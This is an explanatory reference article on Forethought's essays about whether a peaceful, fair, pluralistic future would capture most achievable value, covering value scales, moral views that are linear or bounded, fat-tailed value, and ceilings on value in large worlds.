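# Would a Fair, Pluralistic Future Capture Most of the Value It Could?

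## What does it mean for a future to capture most of the achievable value?

Suppose humanity has survived, no single group has taken control, and people are deciding what to do with the roughly twenty billion galaxies they can reach. Ninety-nine percent of them want a free, happy and peaceful society and care little about what happens beyond it. The other one percent are total utilitarians, who measure a future by the sum of the wellbeing in it and want every galaxy used to make that sum as large as possible. Neither side persuades the other, but they agree to give each person an equal share of the galaxies to use as he or she sees fit. How good is the result compared with the best possible use of the same galaxies?

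A fair pluralistic future is one in which people with different values each keep a say and a share of resources, under rules such as equal division or voting that they could accept without agreeing on what is valuable. The fairness is a matter of procedure and doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since people can divide resources fairly and then waste them.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) provides terms and a scale for this kind of question. The essay belongs to a series from the research organisation Forethought about futures that avoid catastrophe but still fall far short of what was possible. The collected series, *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), also uses the related idea of "viatopia", a state of society from which people can steer towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. Viatopia is easy to confuse with a fair, pluralistic future, but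 viatopia is a good starting point by definition, whereas how close a fair, pluralistic future would come to the best outcome is an open question.

### A scale for whole futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile when all the futures humanity could reach are ordered from worst to best, so only one in ten thousand would be better. Extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. A future above 0.9 is near-best (they also call it a "eutopia"), and a future above 0.5 is mostly-great. Futures worse than extinction have negative values.

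A percentile depends on whose probability distribution is used. If it were the reader's own, the reader could never discover that the best feasible future was better or worse than they had supposed. Anything that made every future better would also raise the benchmark by the same amount, so the world would get no closer to it. MacAskill therefore has in mind the distribution of someone much better informed than anyone alive, but who still doesn't know how chaotic processes will turn out. He also ranks futures relative to a particular moral view. A total utilitarian's best feasible future may have little in common with an environmentalist's, but each has a value of 1 on its own scale.

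An ordering gives ranks and no distances. It can place a pleasant, modest future below a magnificent one without settling whether the gap is a sliver or nearly everything. Gambles supply the distances. Compare a guarantee of some future F with a lottery that yields a best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. At *p* = 1 the lottery is at least as good as any ordinary F; at *p* = 0 it is simply extinction. Somewhere between lies a probability at which the guarantee and the lottery are equally good, and that probability is the value of F:

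v(F) = p, where F is exactly as good as [best feasible future with probability p, extinction with probability 1 − p].

A future is therefore worth less than half the best if a 50–50 gamble between the best and extinction is better than having that future for certain. That is a strong claim to make about a future one would be delighted to live in. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that, if they are right about how rarely the future goes nearly as well as it could, people should often hope for a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction over a guaranteed future that looks wonderful. Eutopia is worth at least 0.9, so a 60% chance of it is worth at least 0.54, which is more than any guaranteed future worth less than 0.5.

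The scale measures how good outcomes are, not what anyone may do to bring them about. As MacAskill says, someone can judge the lottery more valuable and hope for it, yet still think it very wrong to run a 40% risk of extinction on everyone else's behalf.

The method borrows a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which economists ordinarily apply to one person's preferences, and applies it to judgements of which future is better overall. Those judgements have to meet four conditions:

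- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B, and B than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it remains better when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect.

If all four conditions hold, we can represent the judgements with numbers, so that the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. We can choose only two of these numbers freely, just as assigning values to the freezing and boiling points of water fixes the Celsius scale. Setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 therefore fixes all the others.

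Quite a few people's moral views fail one of the conditions. A person may find two futures incomparable, such as a devout world and a secular one full of great art, thinking that neither is better but that they aren't equally good either. This violates completeness, which MacAskill grants is a substantive assumption. Someone who would accept no risk of extinction, however small, for an even better future violates continuity, and the equation above has no solution for them. Others reject the idea of impartial goodness altogether. MacAskill replies that they will still want some substitute for it, if only to be able to say that a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion slightly unhappy people.

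The conditions do, however, leave room for moral views on which rights and duties limit the pursuit of good outcomes, because the scale concerns only the outcomes. People can also use the scale without believing in objective moral facts. It is a separate question whether a share of the best achievable value is the right thing to care about.

MacAskill uses the scale to compare priorities. Suppose the chance of getting through this century without catastrophe is 80%, and the futures that follow survival are worth 0.1 on average, figures he describes as close to his own views. Removing every risk to survival would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of a best feasible future. Bringing every surviving future up to the best would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is thirty-six times as much. If the average were 0.5 instead, the ratio would drop to four. The comparison therefore depends heavily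 on whether 0.1 is roughly right, and on whether people who share power fairly could expect to do better.

### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill use one imagined society, "common-sense utopia", as a test case throughout. A hundred billion people are alive there at any time, about twelve times today's population. They live on Earth or beyond it as they choose, mostly within our solar system. All are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they choose among many cultures and communities. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise again. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

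Most people would call common-sense utopia a superb outcome. It is at least mostly-great on the view that Moorhouse and MacAskill label "easygoing liberalism", on which abundance and freedom are roughly all one can ask for. But its value could be anywhere from almost 1 to almost 0, depending on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, using twice the resources equally well produces twice the value. On a bounded view, value cannot exceed some ceiling, however many resources people use. The linear view puts common-sense utopia at almost 0. Humanity could affect some twenty billion galaxies, so even an ideal society spread over the entire Milky Way would reach only one twenty-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, and common-sense utopia occupies little more than a single star system. A bounded view with a low enough ceiling might put common-sense utopia at 0.8.

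Those two verdicts are the main reason the question about fair pluralistic futures has no single answer. If the linear view is right, common-sense utopia misses nearly all the value that was possible, even though its inhabitants would not notice the loss or be less happy because of it.

### Good by whose lights?

Since every moral view has its own scale, "how much value did they capture?" can mean at least three things.

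Value can mean value according to whichever moral view is correct. Readers who doubt that any view is correct can follow MacAskill and substitute the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. Forethought's series focuses most on this reading. Its drawback is that nobody knows which view is correct, so results based on it are conditional, such as what follows if the correct view is linear.

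Someone who is unsure which view is right can instead average over the views, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three equally likely views, one unbounded and two bounded. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the first and 0.8 on each of the others, so it averages about 0.53 and just qualifies as mostly-great. They distrust this result because it depends on setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view. Doing so assumes that the difference between the two matters equally on each view, an assumption they call arbitrary. On the methods of comparison they find more plausible, the difference is larger on the unbounded view, so that view counts for more and the average for common-sense utopia drops.

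Lastly, we can ask how well each group does by its own values. This doesn't require deciding who is right, and it gives a separate answer for each group. It suits a discussion of fairness, because people deciding whether to accept a rule will look at how their own group does. But a world in which every group gets nearly all it wants may still be a poor one if no group wants what is actually valuable, a problem the correct-view reading avoids. MacAskill also thinks most people today probably have no ordering of futures that meets the four conditions. If so, the answer for them reflects only an idealised version of what they care about.

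The opening case shows how far the readings can differ. Assume that each group uses its galaxies as well as it can by its own standards, and that the utilitarians see almost no value in what the majority does. With equal shares and no trade, the utilitarians, who are one per cent of the population, hold two hundred million galaxies, a hundredth of what they could have used. The majority holds the rest but needs only one galaxy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, describes another arrangement for two such groups, in which the majority builds common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy.

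| Reading | Equal shares, no exchange | Milky Way to the majority, the rest to the utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct view, if the majority is right | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| Correct view, if the utilitarians are right | about 0.01 | close to 1 |
| Average of the two views, equally likely | about 0.5 | close to 1 |
| Each group by its own lights | majority close to 1, utilitarians about 0.01 | both close to 1 |

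Depending on how we read "most of the achievable value", the same future with equal shares is a great success, a near-total loss or a borderline case. We can infer little about the other readings from a result on one, so later sections state which reading each result uses.

### The pessimistic case and the hope of compromise

In August 2025 Moorhouse and MacAskill argued that eutopia is not easy to reach, because only a narrow range of the futures open to humanity captures most of the achievable value. On their view, a future can be rich, free and enormous in scale and still fall short of that. Their claim concerns the futures one should expect if nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best ones, so it does not imply that mostly-great futures are improbable. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers aim at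 flight.

*Convergence and Compromise* asks whether people would aim for a future that captures most of the achievable value. Forethought doubts that most people will come to hold the correct moral view and also be moved to act on it. It has more hope that a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, will do so and then trade with everybody else. The division of the galaxies in the table illustrates how much such trade might achieve. But that example depends on a lucky fit between what the two groups want, since one is content with a single galaxy and the other wants all the rest. Where the prevailing views are all linear and each favours its own highly specific use of resources, Forethought thinks large mutual gains are unlikely. Threats could also destroy much of the value, and so could a concentration of power, because a handful of rulers is less likely to include anyone with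 the right view.

MacAskill once thought the expected value of the future, given survival, was below 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after closer analysis. This estimate is an average over every future in which humanity survives, including those where one group seizes control, so a fair, pluralistic future might do better. He gives no separate estimate for such a future.

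In February 2026, MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor added a proposal for the situation where ordinary trade looks weakest, in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*. Moral public goods are goods that everyone values, whoever funds them. Each group would give up some of what it alone cares about, and the groups would put those resources into something they all value. The three argue that the gains may be especially large when people's preferences are linear in both their private projects and the shared good.

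## Why might a prosperous and peaceful future still fall far short of the best?

Suppose we must choose between common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own intuitions strongly favour the certain utopia, but they think those intuitions are wrong about which option is more valuable. One of their arguments is that a flourishing society could make many separate mistakes. Another is that different uses of the same resources may differ greatly in value. People could still reach a great future if most of them worked out what was valuable and pursued it, so the pessimistic case also needs a reason to doubt that they would.

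### Mistakes that contented people would not notice

For most of the time since farming began, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these arrangements came from prevailing moral beliefs, not scarcity, and that even the victims often did not see them as wrong. They think there is a moral catastrophe today too, meaning a large loss of value compared with what was possible, whether or not anyone is to blame. A cosmopolitan can point to the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases, an opponent of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and an advocate for animals to tens of billions of farm animals living in misery.

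Abundance might solve many of today's problems. A rich enough society would prevent diseases that are cheap to prevent, and it might give up factory farming once alternatives tasted as good and cost less. The argument therefore has to rest on errors that could persist even when everyone is rich, free and satisfied.

Population size is the clearest example. On the total view in population ethics, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a society that could have held vastly more people has lost nearly all its potential value, even if each extra life would have been less happy. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some positive threshold, and subtracts value if it is below, so the larger population could be disastrous. The length of lives matters too. On this view, happy digital beings that each run for one short task might make the future worse than extinction,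 because no life would reach the threshold.

If people own those digital beings as they own software today, the beings might suffer, or live much worse than they could have. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work, and switching them off might mean death on an enormous scale. Giving them full rights would also be risky, because they could multiply faster than humans and, with a vote each, would soon hold most political power. People who think human values are especially important might see that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

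A third kind of error is being wrong about what makes a life go well. Hedonists care only about the quality of experience, objective-list theorists also value things such as knowledge and friendship, and preference theorists ask whether people get what they want. Today they give much the same advice, because money, health and education serve all three aims. A civilisation able to design minds could achieve one aim without the others. It could fill galaxies with beings in permanent bliss that know nothing and love nobody. A hedonist might think this future ideal, while an objective-list theorist might think it nearly worthless. The hedonist might in turn see a world of striving, art and friendship as a tremendous waste.

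A peaceful society could also divide up or use space badly. A rule that gave each star system to whoever reached it first could leave the cosmos with very few owners. Equal shares would give a great deal to people who have no use for it or would squander it. Some environmentalists would want to keep most of the accessible universe as a nature reserve, while other people would see every barren planet as a missed chance for flourishing lives.

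Moorhouse and MacAskill list many more possible errors, including banning the most valuable goods, creating near-identical lives when variety matters, and being impatient. Impatience alone could do great damage. If a society weights each year after 2100 at 2% less than the year before, all the years after 2300 together count for less than the year 2100 by itself.

These errors could last because nobody would complain. Forethought observes that much past moral progress came when mistreated groups protested, went on strike and organised. Chickens and people who never come into existence can't do these things, and designers could build digital servants who never want to.

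In a fair, pluralistic society, different groups could act on different theories of wellbeing or population, so some might get the answer right. But it is harder to let each group decide the legal status of digital minds, and the initial division of space happens only once, for everyone.

### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how one flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future. They treat the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In a footnote, they give six sample scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be 0.71.

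With five factors, the average score is still 0.5, but the expected value of the future is 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, hardly more than the mean, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. If 0.48 counts as the best feasible value, a mostly-great future has to exceed 0.24. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say how often that happens, so the figures from here to the end of the table are this reference's own arithmetic. For a threshold x, with L = −ln x, the chance that the product V exceeds x is

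P(V > x) = 1 − x(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24).

At x = 0.24, this gives about 1.5%. Under the essay's formal definition, however, the best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile, which is 0.64 in this model. That raises the threshold to 0.32, and only about 0.6% of futures pass it.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one feature of the five-factor model and uses the 99.99th percentile as the benchmark.

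| Version of the model | Share of futures that are mostly-great |
|---|---|
| Five independent factors, multiplied | 0.6% |
| Three factors instead of five | 4.5% |
| Ten factors instead of five | 0.08% |
| Five factors that always take the same value as one another | 13% |
| Five independent factors that average 0.8 instead of 0.5 (chance of a score below x is x⁴) | 22% |
| Five independent factors, averaged instead of multiplied | 62% |

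Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that mostly-great futures are a narrow target if they make up less than roughly 1% of futures. In the basic model, their share is below 1% with five factors but not with three, and the essay doesn't establish that there are five. The share depends even more on the typical score for each factor. An average of 0.5 on every factor describes a society that does no better than chance on each question. If people usually get each question mostly right, more than a fifth of futures are mostly-great, although most still aren't.

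The last row shows how much the result depends on multiplying the factors. The case for multiplying them rests on analogy. Someone with good relationships, work and finances but severe depression may be closer in overall wellbeing to an average person than to someone whose life is going well in every respect. Individual wealth also has roughly the distribution one would expect from multiplying many contributing factors. The depression example is persuasive because depression spoils the enjoyment of everything else, but it is less obvious that too little diversity, for example, would spoil a future's happiness in the same way. On a total utilitarian view, though, multiplication is close to exact, because total wellbeing is the number of beings times their average wellbeing.

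The five factors are also unlikely to be independent, since a society that reasons well about population ethics will probably reason well about digital minds too. If the factors were perfectly correlated, the expected value would rise from 1/32 to 1/6, even if the average score on each factor stayed the same. This is a reason to prefer procedures that help a society reason well in general over ones that fix a single issue.

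The model also can't represent futures worse than extinction, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never negative. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept elsewhere in the essay that some futures would be that bad, and large-scale cruelty to digital beings would be an obvious example. Including such futures would lower the mean. Letting the factors go negative wouldn't work, because two negative scores would multiply into a positive one.

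A commenter on the summary raised a different problem. If value is so fragile, then fixing one factor still leaves a future with all the others wrong, perhaps raising its value from a ten-billionth of the best to a billionth. On this argument, the futures worth protecting are those where wealth, better reasoning and better bargaining lead people to get most things right. MacAskill conceded the point if there are a hundred factors, but not necessarily if there are five, and thought the most useful work might lie where value depends on a fairly small number. One could also work on the last remaining error in a society that has avoided all the others, or improve all the factors together. The exchange was about how to respond to fragility and did not settle how fragile value is.

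### The best uses of resources may be far better than good ones

The other argument, which doesn't depend on a list of mistakes, applies most directly to linear views, on which each region of space adds its own value independently of the rest. On these views, some arrangement of matter presumably produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best possible future repeats it as often as possible. The arrangement might be the size of a planet and last for an epoch, or it might be a brief experience of bliss on a computer no bigger than a sugar cube. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that few likely uses of resources would yield even half as much value per unit. If so, a civilisation of free and happy people could fill the universe and still miss most of the possible value.

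Moorhouse and MacAskill claim that value per unit of resources has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few cases are far above all the others. City sizes, personal wealth and citations of scientific papers follow this pattern. They say the same seems true of the value people get from consumer goods relative to cost, and of health programmes in poor countries, for which they cite work by the philosopher Toby Ord.

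This evidence only weakly supports a claim about ultimate value. Some health programmes produce far more years of healthy life per dollar than others, but that doesn't mean one healthy year is worth hundreds of times as much as another. The programmes differ in how well they achieve the same end, whereas the argument depends on the ends themselves differing widely in value.

Reports of intense experience are more relevant. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Fyodor Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that both men were probably exaggerating. They also cite a 2023 survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense,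 and many gave much higher ratios. Taken literally, that is a large gap, but the survey is preliminary and relies on people's ability to put ratios on remembered feelings. It also measures intensity, which is not the same as value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that being uncertain whether the tail is fat is enough to make one's expected distribution fat-tailed. This is mathematically correct, because a small chance of a fat tail dominates the far end of the combined distribution. But someone who is 90% confident that good uses of resources are nearly as good as the best ones should also be 90% confident that a universe full of good uses would be nearly as valuable as possible. They have a reason to care about the other 10%, but their uncertainty doesn't make a mostly-great future unlikely.

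The claim is strongest when applied to all possible uses of resources. Most ways of arranging matter are surely worthless, as Moorhouse and MacAskill say. But people choose among uses that they have some reason to want, and that much smaller set could contain many good options. How many it contains depends on whether people who push hard towards different ideals end up making things that others value. Theories of wellbeing diverge, which is a reason to doubt that they will. Part of this problem goes away if value has a low upper limit, because a society can then make up for inefficient uses with more resources.

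### Would people come to agree on what is best?

People could hit even a narrow target if they aimed at it, but Forethought doubts that most people with power would aim at it, even under reasonably good conditions. Forethought thinks this requires wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Wanting to fight poverty is not enough if the person doesn't care whether that is the best thing to do.

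People now agree widely on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these help with almost any aim, so the agreement is weak evidence of what people would want once they had plenty of them. Forethought compares reflection to two people walking from the same spot, who are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same place, which people who expect views to converge would dispute.

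Past moral progress is also uncertain evidence about the future, because people naturally approve of the history that led to their own values. The trend towards liberal values may be a historical accident, a product of industrial economies or a result of pressure to conform. Some moral views wouldn't count every change as an improvement. If American women had continued to have at least four children each on average, the United States would now have more than a billion people, and a total utilitarian may well see the absence of those extra people as a great loss.

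Wealth might make people more generous, since anyone with even a slight wish to do good would act on it once their own needs were met. But some selfish wishes have no limit, such as the wish to own galaxies as collector's items. Billionaires today hold about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, that yields about $800 billion a year, of which they give away roughly $50 billion, or 6%. This rough comparison provides no evidence that great wealth alone leads people to spend mostly on altruistic ends.

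How much further reflection could achieve depends partly on whether there are objective moral facts, as moral realists believe. Philosophers often treat lasting disagreement as evidence against realism. In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan states the thesis that if there are fundamental moral disagreements, realism is false. A disagreement is fundamental if it would persist among people who are rational, willing to revise their views and fully informed about the non-moral facts. Someone who accepts both this thesis and realism should expect such people to agree in the end.

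Forethought replies that agreeing on moral beliefs would not be enough. If moral facts don't depend on what anyone wants, the truth may well strike most people as weird or even alien. According to internalism, believing that something is wrong gives a person some motive to avoid it. People might therefore prefer not to learn truths that would turn them against their own interests, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalism holds that a moral belief need not motivate the person who holds it, so society could accept the truth and carry on as before, just as many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't.

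If there are no objective moral facts, the gap between morality and motivation narrows, but people have less reason to converge on the same values. Suppose that "better" means what a person would prefer after ideal reflection. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which physical structures produce the most wellbeing and which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has yet had. People who value several goods would also have to agree on how to trade one against another and how quickly returns to each diminish. Even the method of reflection could vary, since people differ in how much weight they give to intuition against simplicity and how far from their present values they are willing to go. A single correct method would settle these questions, but someone who doubts that there are objective moral facts has little reason to believe that such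 a method exists.

This part of the case depends on the fat-tail claim. If thousands of kinds of experience were nearly as good as the best kind, the two utilitarians could choose different ones and each would still think the other's choice nearly ideal. Small disagreements greatly reduce value only if most of the value lies in a few special uses of resources, and there is little evidence that it does.

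There is also a serious case that people would come to agree, since much moral disagreement may rest on factual mistakes or errors in reasoning that better thinking would remove. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* gives the example of a Catholic and a utilitarian who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter. Their ideal worlds are very different. But according to the paper, Catholicism is false and a person can keep believing it only by avoiding certain simple, true thoughts, so the Catholic would change their mind after full reflection and the conflict would disappear. This example doesn't show how many moral disputes are like it. Religious disputes are largely about factual claims, but two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether a trillion good lives are better than a billion superb ones.

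There would be a deeper reason for optimism if we experience goodness directly, much as anyone in agony knows that it hurts. Anyone who had the best experiences would then tend to recognise them as the best. Forethought thinks this idea has some merit but isn't confident in it, and adds that the best experiences may be so alien that most people could not have them.

If something of this kind did draw people together, Forethought thinks it would probably draw in aliens and AI systems too, since shared human preferences are too vague to bring about agreement. Forethought also recommends acting mostly on the assumption that such broad agreement is possible, because the future would then be worth more and efforts to improve it would achieve more. This is a reason to direct effort toward that possibility, but it doesn't make agreement more likely.

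A society may not reach a mostly-great future if no one aims at one. Self-interest has made the world much richer, although few people set out to enrich everyone. But it gives people no reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, or to protect things that are good without being good for anyone, as the beauty of nature may be. People will also pursue knowledge when it is useful, but usually less of it than if they valued it for its own sake.

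Even without general agreement, some people, perhaps a small minority, might come to the correct view and care enough to act on it. But if value increases in proportion to resources, a minority usually can't build a mostly-great future with only its own share. It would have to gain the use of much more, or persuade others to use theirs in ways it also values, and either would require a compromise with people who will never agree with it.

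## Which ways of valuing the future are easy to satisfy, and which are not?

Whether a minority can build a mostly-great future with only its own share of resources depends on how value grows with resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views by that relationship. They call a view "fussy" if, assuming the view is correct, mostly-great futures are a narrow target, and "easygoing" if such futures are common. They conclude that nearly every plausible view is fussy, but for different reasons, some much stronger than others.

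### Linear views

A view is separable if it values each region independently of the rest, and at large scales only linear views are separable. Doubling a city may more than double what its people can do, but Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that such gains even out across galaxies.

Suppose a civilisation uses a share s of the reachable resources, with an average efficiency e compared with the best possible use. The value of its future is then roughly

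v = s × e.

A mostly-great future needs a v above 0.5. A civilisation that used 70% of all resources at 70% of the best efficiency would reach only 0.49, because v is the share of resources used (s) multiplied by the efficiency of their use (e). An ideal society confined to the Milky Way has an e of 1 but an s of almost 0, and no improvement in how its people live can make up for the galaxies it doesn't use. If the best uses of resources are also far better than nearly all others, e will be small for almost any civilisation that isn't aiming at them.

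This reasoning assumes that the best feasible future uses nearly all available resources, but the benchmark is the future at the 99.99th percentile, not the physical maximum. If even that future used only a tenth of the galaxies, a mostly-great future would need to make ideal use of only a twentieth of them.

A person with a linear view might also act as if returns diminished. Someone who thinks infinite value is possible may try to maximise the chance of producing it. They would start with the most promising method, so each further galaxy would add less to that chance. Returns might also diminish for someone who values acausal trade, because they would trade with the best partners first. In acausal trade, civilisations that can't communicate cooperate by each working out what the other would do. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise this objection and leave it largely open, but they note that such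 a future would still have to be devoted to something very specific that hardly anybody now wants.

They spend little time on two other kinds of view. On a superlinear view, twice the resources give more than twice the value, and it could be worth accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly faster. On a sublinear view without a ceiling, each addition counts for less, but the total can grow forever. They set this second kind aside as less plausible and fussier than a view with a ceiling. That comparison may be right, but it doesn't make every such view fussy. Suppose value grows with the logarithm of the number of ideal star systems, and about 10²² are in reach. The Milky Way alone, with roughly 5 × 10¹¹ stars, would then provide about 53% of the value of all the reachable systems, just enough to count as mostly-great.

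### Why put a ceiling on value?

On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia by a factor of almost 10¹⁷. A utopia around one star out of 10²² has roughly 10⁻²² of the value of the best future, while the gamble has an expected value of at least 9 × 10⁻⁶ on the same scale. Many people find it absurd to rank the gamble higher, whether or not anyone should take it, and this is one of the main reasons to believe that value has a ceiling.

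Philosophers call the general problem fanaticism. A view is fanatical if, for any guaranteed good outcome and any probability p, however tiny, some prize is large enough that a chance p of winning it, and otherwise nothing, is better than the guarantee. The usual argument for fanaticism uses a series of small steps. Trading a guaranteed good outcome for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much wellbeing seems an improvement. Making the same trade again lowers the chance to 99.8% and raises the prize to a hundred times the original wellbeing. After 50,000 such trades, the chance of winning anything is about 2 in 10²², even though each trade seemed an improvement.

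A ceiling on value breaks this sequence. If value always lies between V_min and V_max, changing what happens in an event of probability p can change expected value by at most p × (V_max − V_min). Suppose that getting nothing is worth 0 and a guaranteed outcome is worth 80% of V_max. Then a gamble that yields nothing if it fails can't beat the guaranteed outcome if its chance of success is below 80%, whatever the prize.

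The St Petersburg paradox raises the same problem with a single bet. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, and the player wins 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The expected value is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, so the bet is better than any prize it could pay out. Switching to a logarithmic scale removes the problem for these prizes, but faster-growing prizes bring it back for any view that sets no upper limit on value.

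The paradox matters less for humanity's own future than the 0.001% gamble does. The bet in the paradox has infinite expected value only if its prizes are unlimited. If the prizes were ideal star systems and were capped at 10²², the bet would be worth only about 74 of them. A linear view therefore runs into the paradox only if there is some chance that humanity could obtain unlimited resources, whereas the 0.001% gamble arises with the galaxies already in reach.

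A ceiling on value has its own drawback, because it makes value non-separable. How much good it does to create a new life can then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived or how many aliens exist, even though nothing we do affects them.

### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a ceiling most naturally applies to the value of the universe as a whole. They argue that such a view would be linear in practice, because humanity is probably a tiny part of the universe, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight.

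The function f(x) = x/(1 + x) shows how this works. It starts at 0, rises steeply, then flattens out as it approaches 1. Let Z be the amount of good that exists elsewhere whatever we do, X the most that humanity could add, and x the amount it actually adds. On the usual scale, humanity's future is then worth

v = [f(Z + x) − f(Z)] / [f(Z + X) − f(Z)] = (x/X) × (1 + Z + X)/(1 + Z + x).

When Z is very large, the last fraction is almost exactly 1, so v is almost exactly the share x/X, as on a linear view. In the table, X = 10, and the last column shows the case where the rest of the universe contains 153 times as much good as humanity could ever create.

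| Share of its potential that humanity achieves | Value if the universe is otherwise empty | Value with a large background |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.502 |

Achieving a tenth of the future's potential is enough for a mostly-great future if the universe is otherwise empty, but if there is already a large background of value elsewhere, it is worth only a tenth as much as achieving the full potential.

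The number 153 comes from Tarsney and Thomas's *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2024), which notes that the universe appears to be at least 154 times larger than the part we could ever reach. If life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of it should therefore be out of reach. The paper is about the difference between additive views, which value a population by summing what each individual contributes, and non-additive views such as average utilitarianism, which values a population by its average wellbeing.

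They prove that many non-additive views come to agree with additive ones once the background population is large enough. Average utilitarianism is the simplest case. Add n people with average wellbeing a to a background of Z people with average wellbeing c, and the overall average rises by

n(a − c)/(Z + n),

which is close to n(a − c)/Z when Z is much larger than n. The gain is proportional to n, and each new person counts by how far their wellbeing exceeds c. That is a critical-level view with the threshold at c. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for variable-value views, on which extra lives count for less as the population grows, and for several egalitarian views. They found one exception among the views they studied, in which the weight given to each person's wellbeing shrinks geometrically from the worst-off upwards. With a large background, adding one excellent life just below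 the best that already exist can be so bad on that view that no number of even better lives would make up for it.

The size of the background population can greatly change practical judgements. Tarsney and Thomas imagine 10¹⁰ people alive today and 10¹⁷ future people, each twice as well off, who will exist only if humanity avoids a catastrophe that is 50% likely. They ask how much present wellbeing average utilitarians should give up to reduce that risk by one in a billion. The answer is two billionths of everyone's wellbeing with no background population, about four millionths with a background of 10¹³, and 2% with a background of 10²⁰, the same as on the additive view.

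These theorems hold when the background population is large enough, and how large it must be depends on the populations being compared. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past lives, counting only mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs. That is far more than the present human population, but far fewer than the 10⁵² lives that an interstellar civilisation could contain, by one estimate they cite. For a future on that scale, the background would have to consist mainly of aliens, and Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident that aliens exist. If there are no aliens, the large-universe argument fails and a low ceiling does limit what we can achieve.

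The argument also depends on the shape of the curve. A stretch counts as short only relative to the distance over which the curve bends. That distance grows with the total for x/(1 + x), but not for 1 − e⁻ˣ, a curve economists often use to model risk aversion. On the exponential curve, the background cancels out of the calculation, so a tenth of humanity's potential (with X = 10 again) is worth 0.63 times as much as all of it, whether the rest of the universe is empty or teeming. A defender of this curve would have to accept that in a crowded universe the whole human future makes an absurdly small absolute difference. Still, the claim that a ceiling on the whole universe makes no practical difference holds for many concave functions, but not all.

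### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

Placing the ceiling on the value humanity adds, however much value exists elsewhere in the universe, avoids the dependence on aliens. If this ceiling is far above anything humanity could achieve, the view is again linear in practice. The answer changes only if the ceiling is low enough that people could get near it with a small share of the available resources.

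This kind of view conflicts with a basic principle about risk. Suppose that, for every level of goodness, one option gives at least as high a chance of reaching it as another does, and for some levels a higher chance. The option is then said to stochastically dominate the other, and it seems plainly better. Now suppose that it is equally likely that aliens have created 0 units of good or 4, and that humanity has two policies to choose from:

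- The steady policy adds 5 units in either case, so the universe ends up with 5 or 9.
- The lopsided policy adds 10 units if the aliens created nothing and 2 if they created 4, so the universe ends up with 10 or 6.

The lopsided policy dominates, since a 50–50 chance of 6 or 10 is better than a 50–50 chance of 5 or 9. But applying x/(1 + x) to what humanity adds gives the steady policy a value of 0.83 and the lopsided one 0.79. People who chose by this standard would knowingly pick the worse prospect for the universe because their own contribution would be more reliable. They would seem to care about their own record instead of how things go.

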